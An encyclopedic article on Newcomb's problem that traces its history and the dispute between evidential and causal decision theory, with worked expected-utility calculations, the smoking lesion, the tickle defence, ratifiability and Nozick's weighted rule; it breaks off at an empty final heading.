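# Newcomb's Problem and the Predictor That Simulates the Agent

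## The problem and the two arguments

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose when outcomes are uncertain. An agent faces two boxes. The transparent one holds $1,000, and the opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing), and keeps whatever is inside.

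The catch lies in how the opaque box got its contents. Before the agent chose, a predictor with an excellent record forecast the choice. If the predictor expected the agent to take only the opaque box, it put the million in. If it expected the agent to take both, it left the box empty. The agent knows all of this and lacks only the forecast itself. Four outcomes are possible:

| | Forecast: one box (opaque box holds $1,000,000) | Forecast: two boxes (opaque box is empty) |
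|---|---|---|
| Agent takes only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. But with a good predictor, agents rarely end up in the top-right or bottom-left cell, so one-boxers usually get $1,000,000 and two-boxers usually get $1,000. Each observation looks decisive on its own, but they support opposite choices.

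### Newcomb, Nozick and the letters

William Newcomb, a theoretical physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, devised the problem. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard it in 1963 from a mutual friend, Martin David Kruskal of Princeton, at what Nozick later called "the most consequential party I have attended", according to Slate. Nozick published the first paper on it, "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice", in 1969. He had tried the puzzle on friends and students, and reported that almost all of them found the answer perfectly clear but split about evenly over what it was.

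In Nozick's version, both boxes were closed. Later writers made the $1,000 visible to make the problem easier to explain. Schmidtz and Wright point out in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008) that this does not change the problem's structure.

The problem reached a wide public in July 1973, when Martin Gardner described it in his *Scientific American* column. So many readers wrote in that Gardner asked Nozick to go through the letters. Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974) consists mostly of Nozick's reply to them, and it remains a good record of how people on each side argue before they have been taught the standard arguments.

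### Expected utility and dominance

The first of the "two principles of choice" in Nozick's title is to choose the act with the highest expected utility. An act's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Utility is a number that measures how much the agent values an outcome, and probability is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how likely something is. The agent's act and the state together fix the outcome, where a state is a way the world might be.

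Take a student with an exam tomorrow who can spend the evening revising or at the cinema. The states are passing and failing. Say that a pass is worth 10 units of utility and that the film adds 1 unit whatever the result:

| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Revise | 10 | 0 |
| Cinema | 11 | 1 |

If the student revises, the chance of a pass is 90%, and the expected utility is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. If the student goes to the cinema, the chance drops to 40%, and the expected utility is 0.4 × 11 + 0.6 × 1 = 5, so the student should revise.

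Nozick's second principle is dominance: if one option is better in every state, an agent should choose it. Here, seeing the film is better whether the student passes or fails, since the student enjoys the film either way. This is clearly a bad argument for going to the cinema, because revising makes the student more likely to pass.

Now suppose the exam was this morning, and the student has handed in the paper but does not yet know the grade. The table is the same, but studying tonight can no longer affect the result. The dominance argument is now sound, and the student should see the film.

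Newcomb's table has the same structure with bigger numbers, and the dispute is largely over which of the two evenings it resembles. In the statistician Leonard Savage's framework, according to Schmidtz and Wright, each state has a single probability whatever the agent does. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's later theory let the probability of a state vary with the act, as the exam calculation above did, and so explained why dominance can mislead. Nozick found a case where the expected-utility calculation itself might mislead.

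### The argument for one box

Suppose that the predictor is right 99% of the time, about one-boxers and two-boxers alike, and let utility equal dollars. Then the expected utilities are:

- one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
- both boxes: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000

On these figures, one-boxing wins by a wide margin, and it would still win if the predictor were much less reliable. Many of Gardner's correspondents calculated that one-boxing has the higher expected payoff whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 0.5005. This calculation weights each outcome by its probability given the act. Evidential decision theory accepts that weighting and recommends taking one box, while causal decision theory rejects it and recommends taking both.

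One-boxers reply that taking both boxes pays more in both columns only because of how the columns are drawn. A second table in Schmidtz and Wright labels them "the predictor is correct" and "the predictor is mistaken" instead. One-boxing then pays $1,000,000 in the first column and $0 in the second, while two-boxing pays $1,000 and $1,001,000, so neither choice pays more in both. Many readers who wrote to *Scientific American* gave the general principle behind this reply, which is that dominance applies only where the probabilities of the states do not depend on the act. In Newcomb's problem they do, since the chance that the million is in the box is 99% given one-boxing and 1% given two-boxing.

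Other correspondents argued from a simpler game. Robert Heppe of Fairfax, Virginia, wrote that the situation "is isomorphic with one in which the human moves first and openly". If the agent chose in full view and the predictor then filled the box accordingly, nobody would take both boxes. On this view, a reliable forecast is as good as seeing the choice, and the order of events doesn't matter. Nozick thought that Heppe still had to explain why one game is easy and the other hard if they are the same in everything that matters.

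### The argument for both boxes

The two-boxer argues that by the time the agent chooses, the predictor has already either put $1,000,000 in the opaque box or left it empty, and the choice cannot change that. If the money is there, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 and taking only the opaque box yields $1,000,000. If it is not, the figures are $1,000 and $0. Taking both boxes therefore yields $1,000 more in either case.

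Suppose the opaque box has a glass back, and a friend who wishes the agent well sits behind it and can see whether it holds a million dollars or nothing. The friend hopes the agent will take both boxes, because doing so yields a thousand dollars more either way. The agent cannot hear the friend, but can work out the advice in advance because it would be the same in both cases. It seems odd for a rational person to act against advice that they know a better-informed well-wisher would give.

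In Slate's version, the person behind the glass is the agent's wife. Mohan Kalelkar, a physicist at Columbia, wondered whether the box might be like an unmeasured electron, neither full nor empty until the agent opens it. In response, Nozick imagined a similar observer who has been staring into the box for a week. He replied that adding an observer does not seem to change the puzzle, and that it is then hard to maintain that the contents are still undetermined. A one-boxer can accept all of this and still point out that the friend of a two-boxer rarely sees a million dollars, because the predictor is reliable.

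Nozick's main reason for keeping dominance despite the shifting probabilities was a case about a disease. A man knows that his father is either S or T. S died of a painful inherited illness that strikes in the middle thirties, and the man will die of it too if S is his father. The gene for the illness also inclines people towards scholarly life. The man is choosing between graduate school and professional baseball, and would somewhat prefer graduate school. Nozick called it "perfectly wild" to reason that he should play baseball because that choice would be evidence that T is his father. The choice would change what the man should believe about his parentage without affecting who his father is. Nozick concluded that a probabilistic link between act and state is not enough to set dominance aside, and that what matters is whether the act influences the state.

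Nozick acknowledged a weakness in the example. If a man prefers the academic life, that preference is already evidence of the scholarly leaning, and it is unclear whether choosing baseball would tell him anything more. Nozick also warned that nobody can settle a hard case just by comparing it with an easy one, because whatever makes only one of them hard may also be a reason to decide them differently.

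Most of Gardner's two-boxing readers did not try to explain where one-boxers went wrong, but William Bamberger, an economist at Wayne State University, did. He argued that one-boxers compare the average payoff of people who take one box with that of people who take two, when the question is what a given individual would get from each option. His explanation leaves open how the individual should assign probabilities in their own case.

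Many one-boxers thought they could quickly refute the dominance argument, because the predictor would foresee that anyone convinced by it would take both boxes, and would leave the opaque box empty. They assumed that the two-boxer was trying to outwit the predictor. Nozick answered that this misunderstands the two-boxer, who fully expects to leave with $1,000 and still thinks taking both boxes is right, because taking only the opaque box would have left this agent with $0 on this occasion. Several two-boxers among the correspondents regretted that rational people would do worse here than irrational ones, but did not change their minds. One-boxers tend to reply that they end up rich and two-boxers don't.

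Stephen Weiss of Morgantown, West Virginia, proposed a compromise in which one-boxing maximises expectation but two-boxing is the correct decision. Nozick objected that this doesn't explain why the correct decision isn't the one that maximises expectation, which was the original question.

Newcomb himself was a one-boxer. Nozick began as a lukewarm two-boxer, but by the 1990s he thought a rational agent should give some weight to both arguments. He based this on how people respond when the amount in the transparent box changes. He claimed that even resolute two-boxers leave it behind if it holds only $1, and that nearly all one-boxers take it if it holds $900,000. Neither group's own argument justifies the switch. Dominance favours taking both boxes even for one extra dollar, and with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, expected utility still favours one box at $900,000, by 990,000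 to 910,000. If Nozick was right about how people respond, few of them fully trust their own argument.

### The conditions that keep the puzzle intact

A good part of Gardner's mail tried to escape the problem instead of answering it. One reader wanted to scan the boxes first. Another proposed turning to a bystander and selling the contents of whatever he was about to choose for $10,000. To discuss the problem at all, people have to agree on what it rules out. The statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, spells out thirteen conditions that he regards as largely uncontroversial. The ones that carry the weight are these:

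- The predictor fills the opaque box before the agent deliberates, and nobody can change the contents afterwards.
- The predictor is part of the physical world. It works from an examination of the agent, and perhaps from the agent's history, and cannot see the future.
- The agent has ample time to think once the boxes are ready, and is free to reconsider any earlier opinion.
- The predictor is right with the same probability, R, about people who take one box and people who take two.
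- The agent knows the whole setup, including R, and knows nothing else that should alter the probability that the forecast matches the choice.
- The agent cares only about the money from this one episode.

The first two conditions exclude backward causation, in which the choice would cause the earlier forecast. If that were possible, one-boxing would cause the million to be there, and both sides would recommend it. Several of Gardner's correspondents were willing to believe in backward causation if the predictor's record held up. Newcomb had a variant meant to embarrass them, in which the predictor writes down a whole number and leaves it in the box, and the agent wins the million only if the number is prime. It seems that no choice can make a number prime. Nozick thought a believer in backward causation could reply that the choice would only need to affect which number the predictor wrote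 down, not whether that number is prime.

The timing of the agent's deliberation matters. Some of Gardner's readers said they would try to settle on one box if the predictor made its forecast after they had started thinking about the problem, and would take both if it had made the forecast earlier. They were partly right, because thinking that happens before the forecast might influence it through ordinary forward causation, and then the two arguments need not conflict. Neal therefore has the agent deliberate in a separate room, with paper and pencil, after the predictor has filled the boxes. He objects to versions that leave the agent only a minute, or less than half a second, between forecast and choice.

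The condition on R rules out predictors that are accurate only because most people make the same choice. *Scientific American*'s readers preferred one box by about five to two, so, as Slate observed, a predictor who forecast "one box" for every one of them would have been right more than 70% of the time without any skill. That predictor would be wrong about every two-boxer, and an agent facing it should obviously take both boxes, since the million is there regardless. The puzzle requires a predictor that is reliable about both one-boxers and two-boxers. The requirement about the agent's other knowledge ensures that nothing else they know, such as that they live in Paris, have a headache or hated their decision theory course, gives them reason to think the predictor is more or less reliable in their own case than its general record suggests.

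Nozick also stipulated that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it expects the agent to decide at random, so the agent can't avoid the problem by randomizing. Limiting the problem to a single episode removes the most practical reason for one-boxing, since someone who expected to play again might well give up $1,000 to look like a one-boxer. Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem* also specifies that the predictor never plays with the same person twice, and suggests that the transparent box burns up if the agent leaves it behind, so that no one can come back for it or give it to somebody else.

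### What people choose

*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports on a 2020 survey of professional philosophers. Of the 1,071 who answered the question on Newcomb's problem, 39.0% accepted or leaned towards taking two boxes, 31.2% favoured one, and 30.8% gave some other answer, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*. The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because respondents could endorse more than one answer. Another 714 people skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough. Decision theorists favoured two boxes by a wider margin, 73% to 21% among the 48 in the same survey, according to a breakdown in *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*. That may reflect a better grasp of the arguments or what decision theorists learn from their teachers, and we can't tell which from a count of 48 people.

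By contrast, of the first 148 Gardner readers who tried to resolve the paradox, 89 had favored taking one box and 37 had favored taking both. The rest recommended cheating or thought the setup was impossible. These readers were volunteers who had just read a case for each side. In a controlled study by MacCrimmon and Larson in 1979, 17 of 19 participants took one box, though some may have thought their choice could affect the earlier forecast.

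In *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky tested a version of the problem that left little room for backward causation. The predictor was a fictitious computer program that supposedly forecast each participant's choice from an existing database. Even so, 26 of the 40 participants (65%) took one box, and the other 14 took both. Shafir and Tversky held that nobody has grounds for one-boxing without backward causation. They attributed the result to "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if their choice could affect the contents of the box without believing that it can. This diagnosis assumes that two-boxing is correct. A participant who calculated expected utility would also have taken one box, without any quasi-magical thinking.

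Later experiments cast doubt on how firm any such percentage is. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* presents the problem as a game show. The host offers the player $1,000, and a machine that has never erred in two million forecasts has already paid $1,000,000 into the player's bank account if it predicted that the player would refuse. In the first experiment, 84 of 99 participants (84.8%) refused the thousand, which amounts to one-boxing. In the second, 61 of 92 (66.3%) took the thousand.

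The share of one-boxers fell by about 51 percentage points between the two experiments, although both posed what is, on paper, the same problem. The researchers had changed three things. They added a sentence to specify that the machine collects its information before the player arrives. They asked four comprehension questions instead of two, so that participants also had to work out what happens when the machine is wrong. And they recruited through a different website. They suspect that the extra questions caused most of the drop, since Shafir and Tversky's program had also based its forecasts on earlier data and most people still took one box. Because they made all three changes at once, this remains a guess. In both experiments, the researchers also excluded more than two thirds of their recruits for failing attention checks or comprehension questions.

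## Evidential and causal decision theory

One-boxers and two-boxers both hold that a rational agent maximises expected utility, and they start from the same payoffs and predictor. Neither side disputes the expected utility formula for ordinary decisions, but they disagree about which probabilities belong in the calculation for Newcomb's problem.

### Savage's formula and the choice of states

In Savage's framework, the expected utility of an act is

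EU(act) = Σ P(state) × u(act, state)

P(state) is the agent's probability for a state, u(act, state) is the utility of doing the act in that state, and Σ sums over all the states. Using the same P(state) for every act works as long as the states are independent of the acts. Savage considered only such problems, in which evidential and causal decision theory agree, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*.

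The formula leads to bad choices when the states depend on the act. Suppose the student choosing between revision and the cinema assumes a 65% chance of passing either way. Revising then scores 6.5 and the cinema 7.5, because the calculation leaves out the effect of revising on the grade.

The states therefore have to be independent of the acts, and the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* separates three senses of "independent". A state is logically independent of an act if every combination of the two is possible. It is probabilistically independent if learning that the agent did the act would not change the state's probability, and causally independent if the act has no influence on it. Logical independence is too weak, since it is possible to revise and fail. Requiring probabilistic independence gives evidential decision theory, and requiring causal independence gives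 causal decision theory. Usually it makes no difference which we require, because an act that changes the probability of a state normally does so by influencing it.

In Newcomb's problem it does make a difference. The usual table has the states "full" and "empty", and the one-boxers' alternative divides the same possibilities by whether the forecast is right:

| | Predictor is right | Predictor is wrong |
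|---|---|---|
| Agent takes only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Dominance favours two boxes in the usual table and has no application in this one. Each way of dividing the possibilities passes one test of independence and fails the other:

| States | Probabilistically independent of the choice? | Causally independent of the choice? |
|---|---|---|
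| Full or empty | No | Yes |
| Right or wrong | Yes | No |

The agent's choice is strong evidence about whether the box is full, but can't influence whether it is. The choice does influence whether the predictor is right. If the forecast was "one box", the agent makes it right by taking one box and wrong by taking both. But the choice is no evidence about whether the predictor is right, because the probability of that is R for both one-boxers and two-boxers.

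Savage's formula favors one-boxing or two-boxing depending on how we define the states. If the states are whether the predictor is right or wrong, and R = 0.99, one-boxing scores $990,000 and two-boxing scores $11,000. If the states are whether the opaque box is full or empty, two-boxing scores $1,000 more than one-boxing.

Some divisions are clearly unacceptable. If the columns are the amounts the agent might leave with ($0, $1,000, $1,000,000 and $1,001,000), the column alone fixes the payoff, so Savage's formula gives every act the same expected utility. David Lewis, a philosopher and two-boxer, pointed this out in 1981.

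An argument from dominance needs a rule about which decision tables count. Schmidtz and Wright propose that an agent may rely on dominance if the states can be divided so that their probabilities do not depend on the act and one option is better in every column. Two-boxers say that "full" and "empty" meet this condition because nothing the agent does can affect the contents of the box. One-boxers disagree because the probability of "full" changes with the choice. The two sides use "depend" in different senses, and the tables alone don't show which sense matters.

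### Jeffrey's formula and the 0.5005 threshold

Richard Jeffrey's theory drops the requirement of independence and lets the probability of each state vary with the act:

V(act) = Σ P(state | act) × u(act, state)

Evidential decision theory weights each outcome by P(state | act), the probability of the state given the act, which is the probability of both divided by the probability of the act. At R = 0.99, this gives the one-boxer's expected values of $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both.

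Jeffrey's formula gives the same figures whether the columns are "full" and "empty" or "right" and "wrong". The way the states are divided makes no difference, provided that each act and state together settle everything the agent cares about. This is an advantage because the agent doesn't have to know anything about causes before drawing up the table.

To derive the threshold that Gardner's correspondents calculated, we can leave R as a letter:

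- V(one box) = 1,000,000R
- V(both boxes) = 1,000R + 1,001,000(1 − R) = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000R

One-boxing has the higher value when 2,000,000R > 1,001,000, or R > 0.5005. At exactly 0.5005, both options are worth $500,500. The threshold is close to 0.5 because the million is a thousand times the sum in the transparent box. Neal notes that if it were only ten times as large, the predictor would have to be right more than 55% of the time.

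Evidential decision theory therefore recommends taking one box even with a rather poor predictor. At 60% accuracy, the expected value is $600,000 for taking one box and $401,000 for taking both. Nozick presumed everyone would take both boxes at that accuracy, and thought the problem would divide people only if the predictor was almost certain to be right. Neal doubts this, and points out that many philosophers discuss the problem with a predictor who is right 90% of the time.

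The predictor's accuracy can differ between people who take one box and people who take two. Arvid Sjölander, a statistician at the Karolinska Institute, derives the general condition in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026). Evidential decision theory recommends one box if the probability of a two-box forecast for someone who takes two boxes exceeds the probability of that forecast for someone who takes one by more than the small prize divided by the large one, here 0.001. If the predictor forecasts one box for everybody, the difference is zero, so even an evidential theorist would take both boxes.

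All these probabilities have to be the agent's own, given everything the agent knows. A predictor's record of 99% accuracy is only a guide to them. An agent with any further clue about the forecast has to use it, and the tickle defence depends on this requirement.

### Three versions of the causal formula

Causal decision theorists object that P(state | act) measures evidence rather than influence. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will too, but the first toss doesn't influence the second. Similarly, taking only one box is evidence that the million is there, but doesn't help put it there. They argue that since we choose in order to bring about good outcomes, the formula should use a probability that reflects what the act would bring about. There are several ways to define such a probability.

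The oldest uses counterfactuals, which are statements about what would happen if something were the case. Robert Stalnaker suggested it in a letter to Lewis in 1972, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in a paper of 1978:

U(act) = Σ P(if I did the act, the state would obtain) × u(act, state)

The probability of "If I took one box, it would be full" depends on how we read the "if". *Two-boxing is irrational*, which defends one-boxing, gives the example of someone who always sleeps eight hours and says that if they had got up at 6am, they would have gone to bed at 10pm. This sounds natural, but the reasoning runs backwards, from a change in the morning to a change the night before. Philosophers call such statements backtracking counterfactuals, and Gibbard and Harper exclude them. They hold the past fixed and change only the act and what follows from it. The statement about the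 box is then true exactly when the box is already full, so its probability is the probability that the box is full.

Counterfactuals cause trouble when the world is a matter of chance. It may be neither true nor false that a coin would land heads if someone tossed it, and then the probabilities in the formula need not add up to 1. Lewis avoided this in 1981 by putting the causal information into the states. A dependency hypothesis, in his terms, is a complete account of how the things that the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what the agent does now. Writing K for such a hypothesis, his formula is:

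U(act) = Σ P(K) × u(act, K)

In Newcomb's problem, causal decision theory requires the agent to consider only two states, one in which the opaque box is full and one in which it is empty. The agent cannot influence which state holds, so each has the same probability whichever act the agent chooses. The calculation uses Savage's formula, with the added rule that the states must be ones the agent cannot influence.

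A version from statistics builds on the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who represents causes as arrows in a diagram. For Newcomb's problem, we draw one arrow from the agent's earlier traits to the choice and another from the same traits to the forecast. The forecast has an arrow to the contents of the box, and the contents and the choice each have an arrow to the payoff. If we observe someone taking one box, we can reason back along the arrows to the person's traits, and from there forward to the forecast and the contents. Pearl distinguishes this from an intervention, in which we delete every arrow that leads into the choice and set the choice ourselves. He writes do(act) for this, and the formula becomes:

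U(act) = Σ P(state | do(act)) × u(act, state)

Once the arrows into the choice are removed, setting the choice to "one box" gives no information about the traits, so the probability that the box is full does not change.

The versions can differ when a problem breaks their background assumptions, but in Newcomb's problem they agree. *Preface to this edition* (2016), written for a reissue of a book by the philosopher Ellery Eells, recalls that the early versions soon turned out to be the same theory, given some auxiliary assumptions. Let p be the agent's probability that the opaque box is full. Every version gives:

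- U(one box) = 1,000,000p
- U(both boxes) = 1,001,000p + 1,000(1 − p) = 1,000,000p + 1,000

Two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever p is:

| Probability that the box is full | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| 0.50 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $991,000 |

The result does not depend on how the table divides the states either. "If I took both boxes, the predictor would be wrong" is true exactly when the forecast was "one box", so the counterfactual formula gives the same figures whether the states are "right" and "wrong" or "full" and "empty". The result also holds for a predictor who never errs. Some philosophers think that the choice is then between $1,000,000 and $1,000, and that anyone should take one box. The causal theorist replies that an agent who takes the million would still have done better by taking both boxes.

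An agent who is confident of taking both boxes should put p at about 0.01, so two-boxing has an expected value of $11,000 on both the causal and evidential formulas. The formulas differ on the value of one-boxing, the option this agent gives up. It is worth $990,000 on the evidential formula and $10,000 on the causal formula.

### The smoking lesion

Causal theorists need a case in which following the evidence looks plainly foolish. Nozick gave one about a man who avoids graduate school, and the best-known later case is about smoking. In the 1950s, when people learned that smokers have far higher rates of lung cancer, tobacco companies promoted the false idea that a gene causes both the desire to smoke and the disease. We can easily imagine a world in which this idea is true.

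Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, give a version with the same stakes as Newcomb's problem, which they credit to the philosopher Brian Skyrms. An arterial lesion makes people love smoking, and 99% of those who have it develop a fatal lung cancer. Of those without it, 1% do. Smoking itself is harmless. An agent gains 1,000 units of utility by smoking and 1,000,000 by not dying of cancer:

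| | No cancer | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Refrain | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Smoke | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

To apply Jeffrey's formula, we also need to know how well smoking indicates the lesion. Suppose that 90% of smokers have it and 10% of non-smokers do. The probability of cancer is then 89.2% given smoking and 10.8% given refraining, and the values are:

- V(refrain) = 0.892 × 1,000,000 = 892,000
- V(smoke) = 0.108 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 109,000

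Evidential decision theory seems to recommend giving up a harmless pleasure to avoid a bad sign. The causal formula uses the same probability of cancer for both acts, so smoking scores 1,000 units higher. Most people who accept the story's assumptions think the agent should smoke. Gibbard and Harper argued that a consistent agent must treat the two problems alike, either smoking and taking both boxes or refraining and taking one. Functional decision theory rejects this pairing and recommends smoking but taking only one box.

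The example is imperfect. Smoking is hard to imagine as harmless, so some of our reaction may come from what we know about real cigarettes. The lesion also works by making people love smoking, which an agent would probably notice. Nozick saw the same weakness in his own example.

### The tickle defence

Evidential theorists turned this weakness into a reply. Consider an agent who feels a strong craving for a cigarette. The craving is evidence of the lesion, and once the agent has taken it into account, smoking provides no further evidence. Suppose that 95% of people with the craving have the lesion, whether or not they smoke. Their probability of cancer is then 94.1% in either case. Jeffrey's formula gives 59,000 for refraining and 60,000 for smoking, so the agent should smoke. This reply is called the tickle defence because it relies on an inner sensation, or "tickle", that the agent can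 detect before choosing.

Eells extended it to Newcomb's problem in the early 1980s. The choice and the forecast have a common cause, namely the agent's beliefs and desires. An agent who knows those beliefs and desires already has whatever evidence they carry about the forecast, and the choice adds none. In the language of probability, the common cause screens off the choice from the forecast:

P(full | beliefs and desires, one box) = P(full | beliefs and desires, both boxes)

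If the probability that the box is full is the same for both acts, the expected value of two-boxing is $1,000 higher under Jeffrey's formula, just as it is under the causal formula. Eells had therefore found a way to reach the causal theory's recommendation without adopting that theory, but this doesn't help an evidential theorist who wants to one-box.

Critics have mostly attacked Eells's assumptions about self-knowledge. Lewis and John Pollock objected that some agents don't know their own desires, or don't act on them, and that a theory of rational choice should give them good advice too. Paul Horwich pointed out that even an agent who knows all their desires may not know how these lead to a choice. Such an agent may doubt that they will choose by maximising expected utility, and then their choice still gives them evidence about the forecast. Eells answered with a version in which the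 agent keeps taking note of their own inclinations during deliberation. Howard Sobel argued that this version still doesn't always match causal decision theory, and that where it gives the right advice, it does so for the wrong reasons.

In 2023, Simon Huttegger analyzed step-by-step deliberation in Newcomb's problem and found that evidential and causal deliberation can converge on taking both boxes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he noted that they may not converge if the predictor knows more about the agent's decision-making than the agent does. A predictor good enough for Newcomb's problem might well know more.

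Neal's conditions for the problem exclude the tickle defence. Under these conditions, nothing the agent knows, including "an initial inclination to take one box", may change the probability that the forecast matches the choice. An agent who could infer the forecast from a feeling would face a different problem. Neal also observes that Eells's assumption that every participant is rational violates this condition.

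An evidential theorist can therefore smoke in the smoking case and take one box in Newcomb's problem, a combination Gibbard and Harper thought inconsistent. In the smoking case, the agent feels a craving, and once they know about it, smoking gives no further evidence of the lesion, so the agent smokes. Newcomb's problem as Neal defines it involves no such feeling, so the agent takes one box. The causal theorist can respond by describing a lesion that affects the choice without causing a noticeable craving. Evidential decision theory then again recommends not smoking, although it is harder to say whether an agent whose lesion bypasses their desires is making a decision.

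### Ratifiability

Jeffrey himself did not defend one-boxing. According to *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (Skyrms 1990), cases like Newcomb's problem convinced Jeffrey that his own formula does not always identify the best choice. He wanted to correct it without bringing in causes, and in the 1983 second edition of his book he added the requirement that the agent choose a ratifiable act, which Skyrms explains informally as one that is "optimal if chosen". *Metatickles and Ratificationism* places this among the conservative revisions of evidential decision theory, in contrast to the radical step of adopting a causal theory.

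The test separates the decision from the act that carries it out. The agent imagines having finally decided on an option, works out how likely the states would be given that decision, and then checks whether the chosen act still has the highest expected utility. Suppose the predictor forecasts decisions and is right 99% of the time:

| Final decision | Probability that the box is full | Value of taking one box | Value of taking both |
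|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 0.99 | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| Both boxes | 0.01 | $10,000 | $11,000 |

An agent who has decided to take one box would do better to take both at the last moment, so one-boxing is not ratifiable. Two-boxing is ratifiable because an agent who has decided to take both boxes has no reason to switch. Jeffrey's revised theory therefore recommends two-boxing, the only ratifiable option.

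The table assumes that a last-minute change of mind gives no evidence about the forecast. That assumption fails if the predictor forecasts the act itself, including any slips and reversals. An agent who decides on one box but then takes both should then expect the opaque box to be empty. One-boxing therefore becomes ratifiable and, by the same reasoning, two-boxing no longer is. The result depends on exactly what the predictor forecasts, which most descriptions of the problem do not specify.

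Jeffrey conceded in his last book (2004) that ratifiability does not always bring evidential decision theory into line with causal decision theory. James Joyce, a causal theorist, argued that the test is not purely evidential, because the reason for caring about it is causal. Some problems have no ratifiable option, as when a man must choose between two cities and Death has predicted which one he will choose.

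When they work, both repairs make evidential decision theory recommend taking both boxes. They appeal to someone who agrees with the causal theorist about what to do but would rather not rely on causation. Committed one-boxers have to defend the original formula.

### The defence of the evidential answer

The philosopher Arif Ahmed defends evidential decision theory most fully, in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014). His case for one-boxing begins with average returns. He and Huw Price argued in 2012 that one-boxing "has a better average return" than two-boxing. If the predictor is right 95% of the time, as they supposed, one-boxers average $950,000 and two-boxers $51,000.

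Bamberger, the economist who wrote to Gardner, had objected to this kind of argument because an individual's prospects may differ from the group's average. Ahmed answers that nobody facing Newcomb's problem has evidence that relevantly distinguishes them from the others who face it. If so, an agent has no basis for expecting anything other than the average payoff for the option they take, and the average is far higher for taking one box.

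This is a good answer to someone who claims to be an exception to the predictor's record. It is less effective against a two-boxer who admits to being typical and already expects to leave with about $1,000. This two-boxer objects that one-boxers had a full box in front of them and two-boxers had an empty one, so the averages do not compare different choices from the same boxes. Neal also observes that the argument from averages applies just as well to a predictor who is right 51% of the time. Ahmed can accept that. He describes Newcomb's problem as a situation that "never will face any real person", but he has also constructed bets that causal decision theory seems to get wrong.

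*Two-boxing is irrational* argues from the agent's aims instead. Someone who has just decided to take both boxes can't say that they aim to get as much money as possible, because they believe that they will get $1,000 and that one-boxers get $1,000,000. They can only say that they want to get more than they would have got by taking one box. According to the paper, an aim that can be stated only with a "would" justifies an act only if it leads to an aim that can be stated without it. For example, a businessman may want to earn more than his rival would have earned in the same deal. If he thinks the rival would have made a million, he therefore aims to make more than a million. The two-boxer now believes that the opaque box is empty, so their comparison leads only to the aim of getting more than nothing, which one-boxing would also achieve.

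The argument identifies the disagreement well. Lewis, whom the paper quotes, similarly said that one-boxers rely on what will happen if they take one box, and two-boxers on what would happen if they did. But a two-boxer has little reason to accept the principle about aims. They may also reply that they want to leave with all the money on the table, an aim they can state without "would". A one-boxer will say that nobody wants all the money on a table for its own sake when the alternative comes with a million.

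Horwich (1985), in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem*, thought that intuitions about familiar decisions could not settle the matter, because the two theories agree about them. He rejected the causal theory because he thought it was more complex and implied that in some situations every available act would be irrational. He also objected that it treats the past and the future differently for no good reason, and that it separates what an agent ought to do from what the agent ought to hope to do. A causal theorist would accept most of this description but deny that these are faults. They would say that we treat the past and the future differently when we decide because we can influence only the future.

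### Nozick's weighted rule

Nozick had found a similar split inside individual people, who seem to change sides when the amount in the transparent box changes. In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), he proposed a rule that makes sense of this. The agent calculates both expected utilities, multiplies each by a weight and adds the results:

DV(act) = w × V(act) + (1 − w) × U(act)

DV is the act's "decision value", V is its evidential expected utility and U is its causal expected utility. For simplicity, the weights here sum to 1, and w is the weight of the evidential side. Nozick's full rule has another term, for what an act symbolises, which has no role when the agent cares only about money. Nozick thought that both kinds of reason are legitimate and each deserves some influence, so the weights do not express doubt about which theory is true.

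Let the transparent box hold k dollars and the predictor be right 99% of the time. On the evidential formula, one-boxing is ahead by 980,000 − k. On the causal formula, two-boxing is ahead by k. The weighted rule therefore favours one box when w × (980,000 − k) is greater than (1 − w) × k, which simplifies to:

k < 980,000 × w

An agent who gives evidential and causal reasoning equal weight leaves the transparent box behind if it holds less than $490,000 and takes it if it holds more. This matches Nozick's description of people who leave the box when it holds $1 and take it when it holds $900,000. With the standard $1,000 in the box, an agent who gives evidential reasoning a weight above about 0.001 will one-box.

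In the smoking lesion case, on the figures used earlier, an evidential weight of about 0.0013 is enough to make the same agent give up smoking, although they know that smoking does no harm. Anyone who finds this absurd will want the weight to be practically zero, but then the rule also recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Nozick's proposal describes how people respond to changing stakes better than either theory alone does, but it gives no independent way to choose the weights.

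The arithmetic is also consistent with people taking one box because they suspect that their choice could affect the contents. Schmidtz and Wright take both boxes if they know that the choice has no effect on the contents, but say that they would have reason to take one if they could not rule out an effect. Suppose an agent gives probability q to the hypothesis that the choice influences the forecast. Causal decision theory then recommends one box when q is greater than 1,000/980,000, or about one in a thousand, so even someone who reasons causally could take one box because of a slight doubt about the story. The standard conditions exclude such doubts, but people who hear the problem for the first time may still have them.

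### A causal model that includes the decision theory

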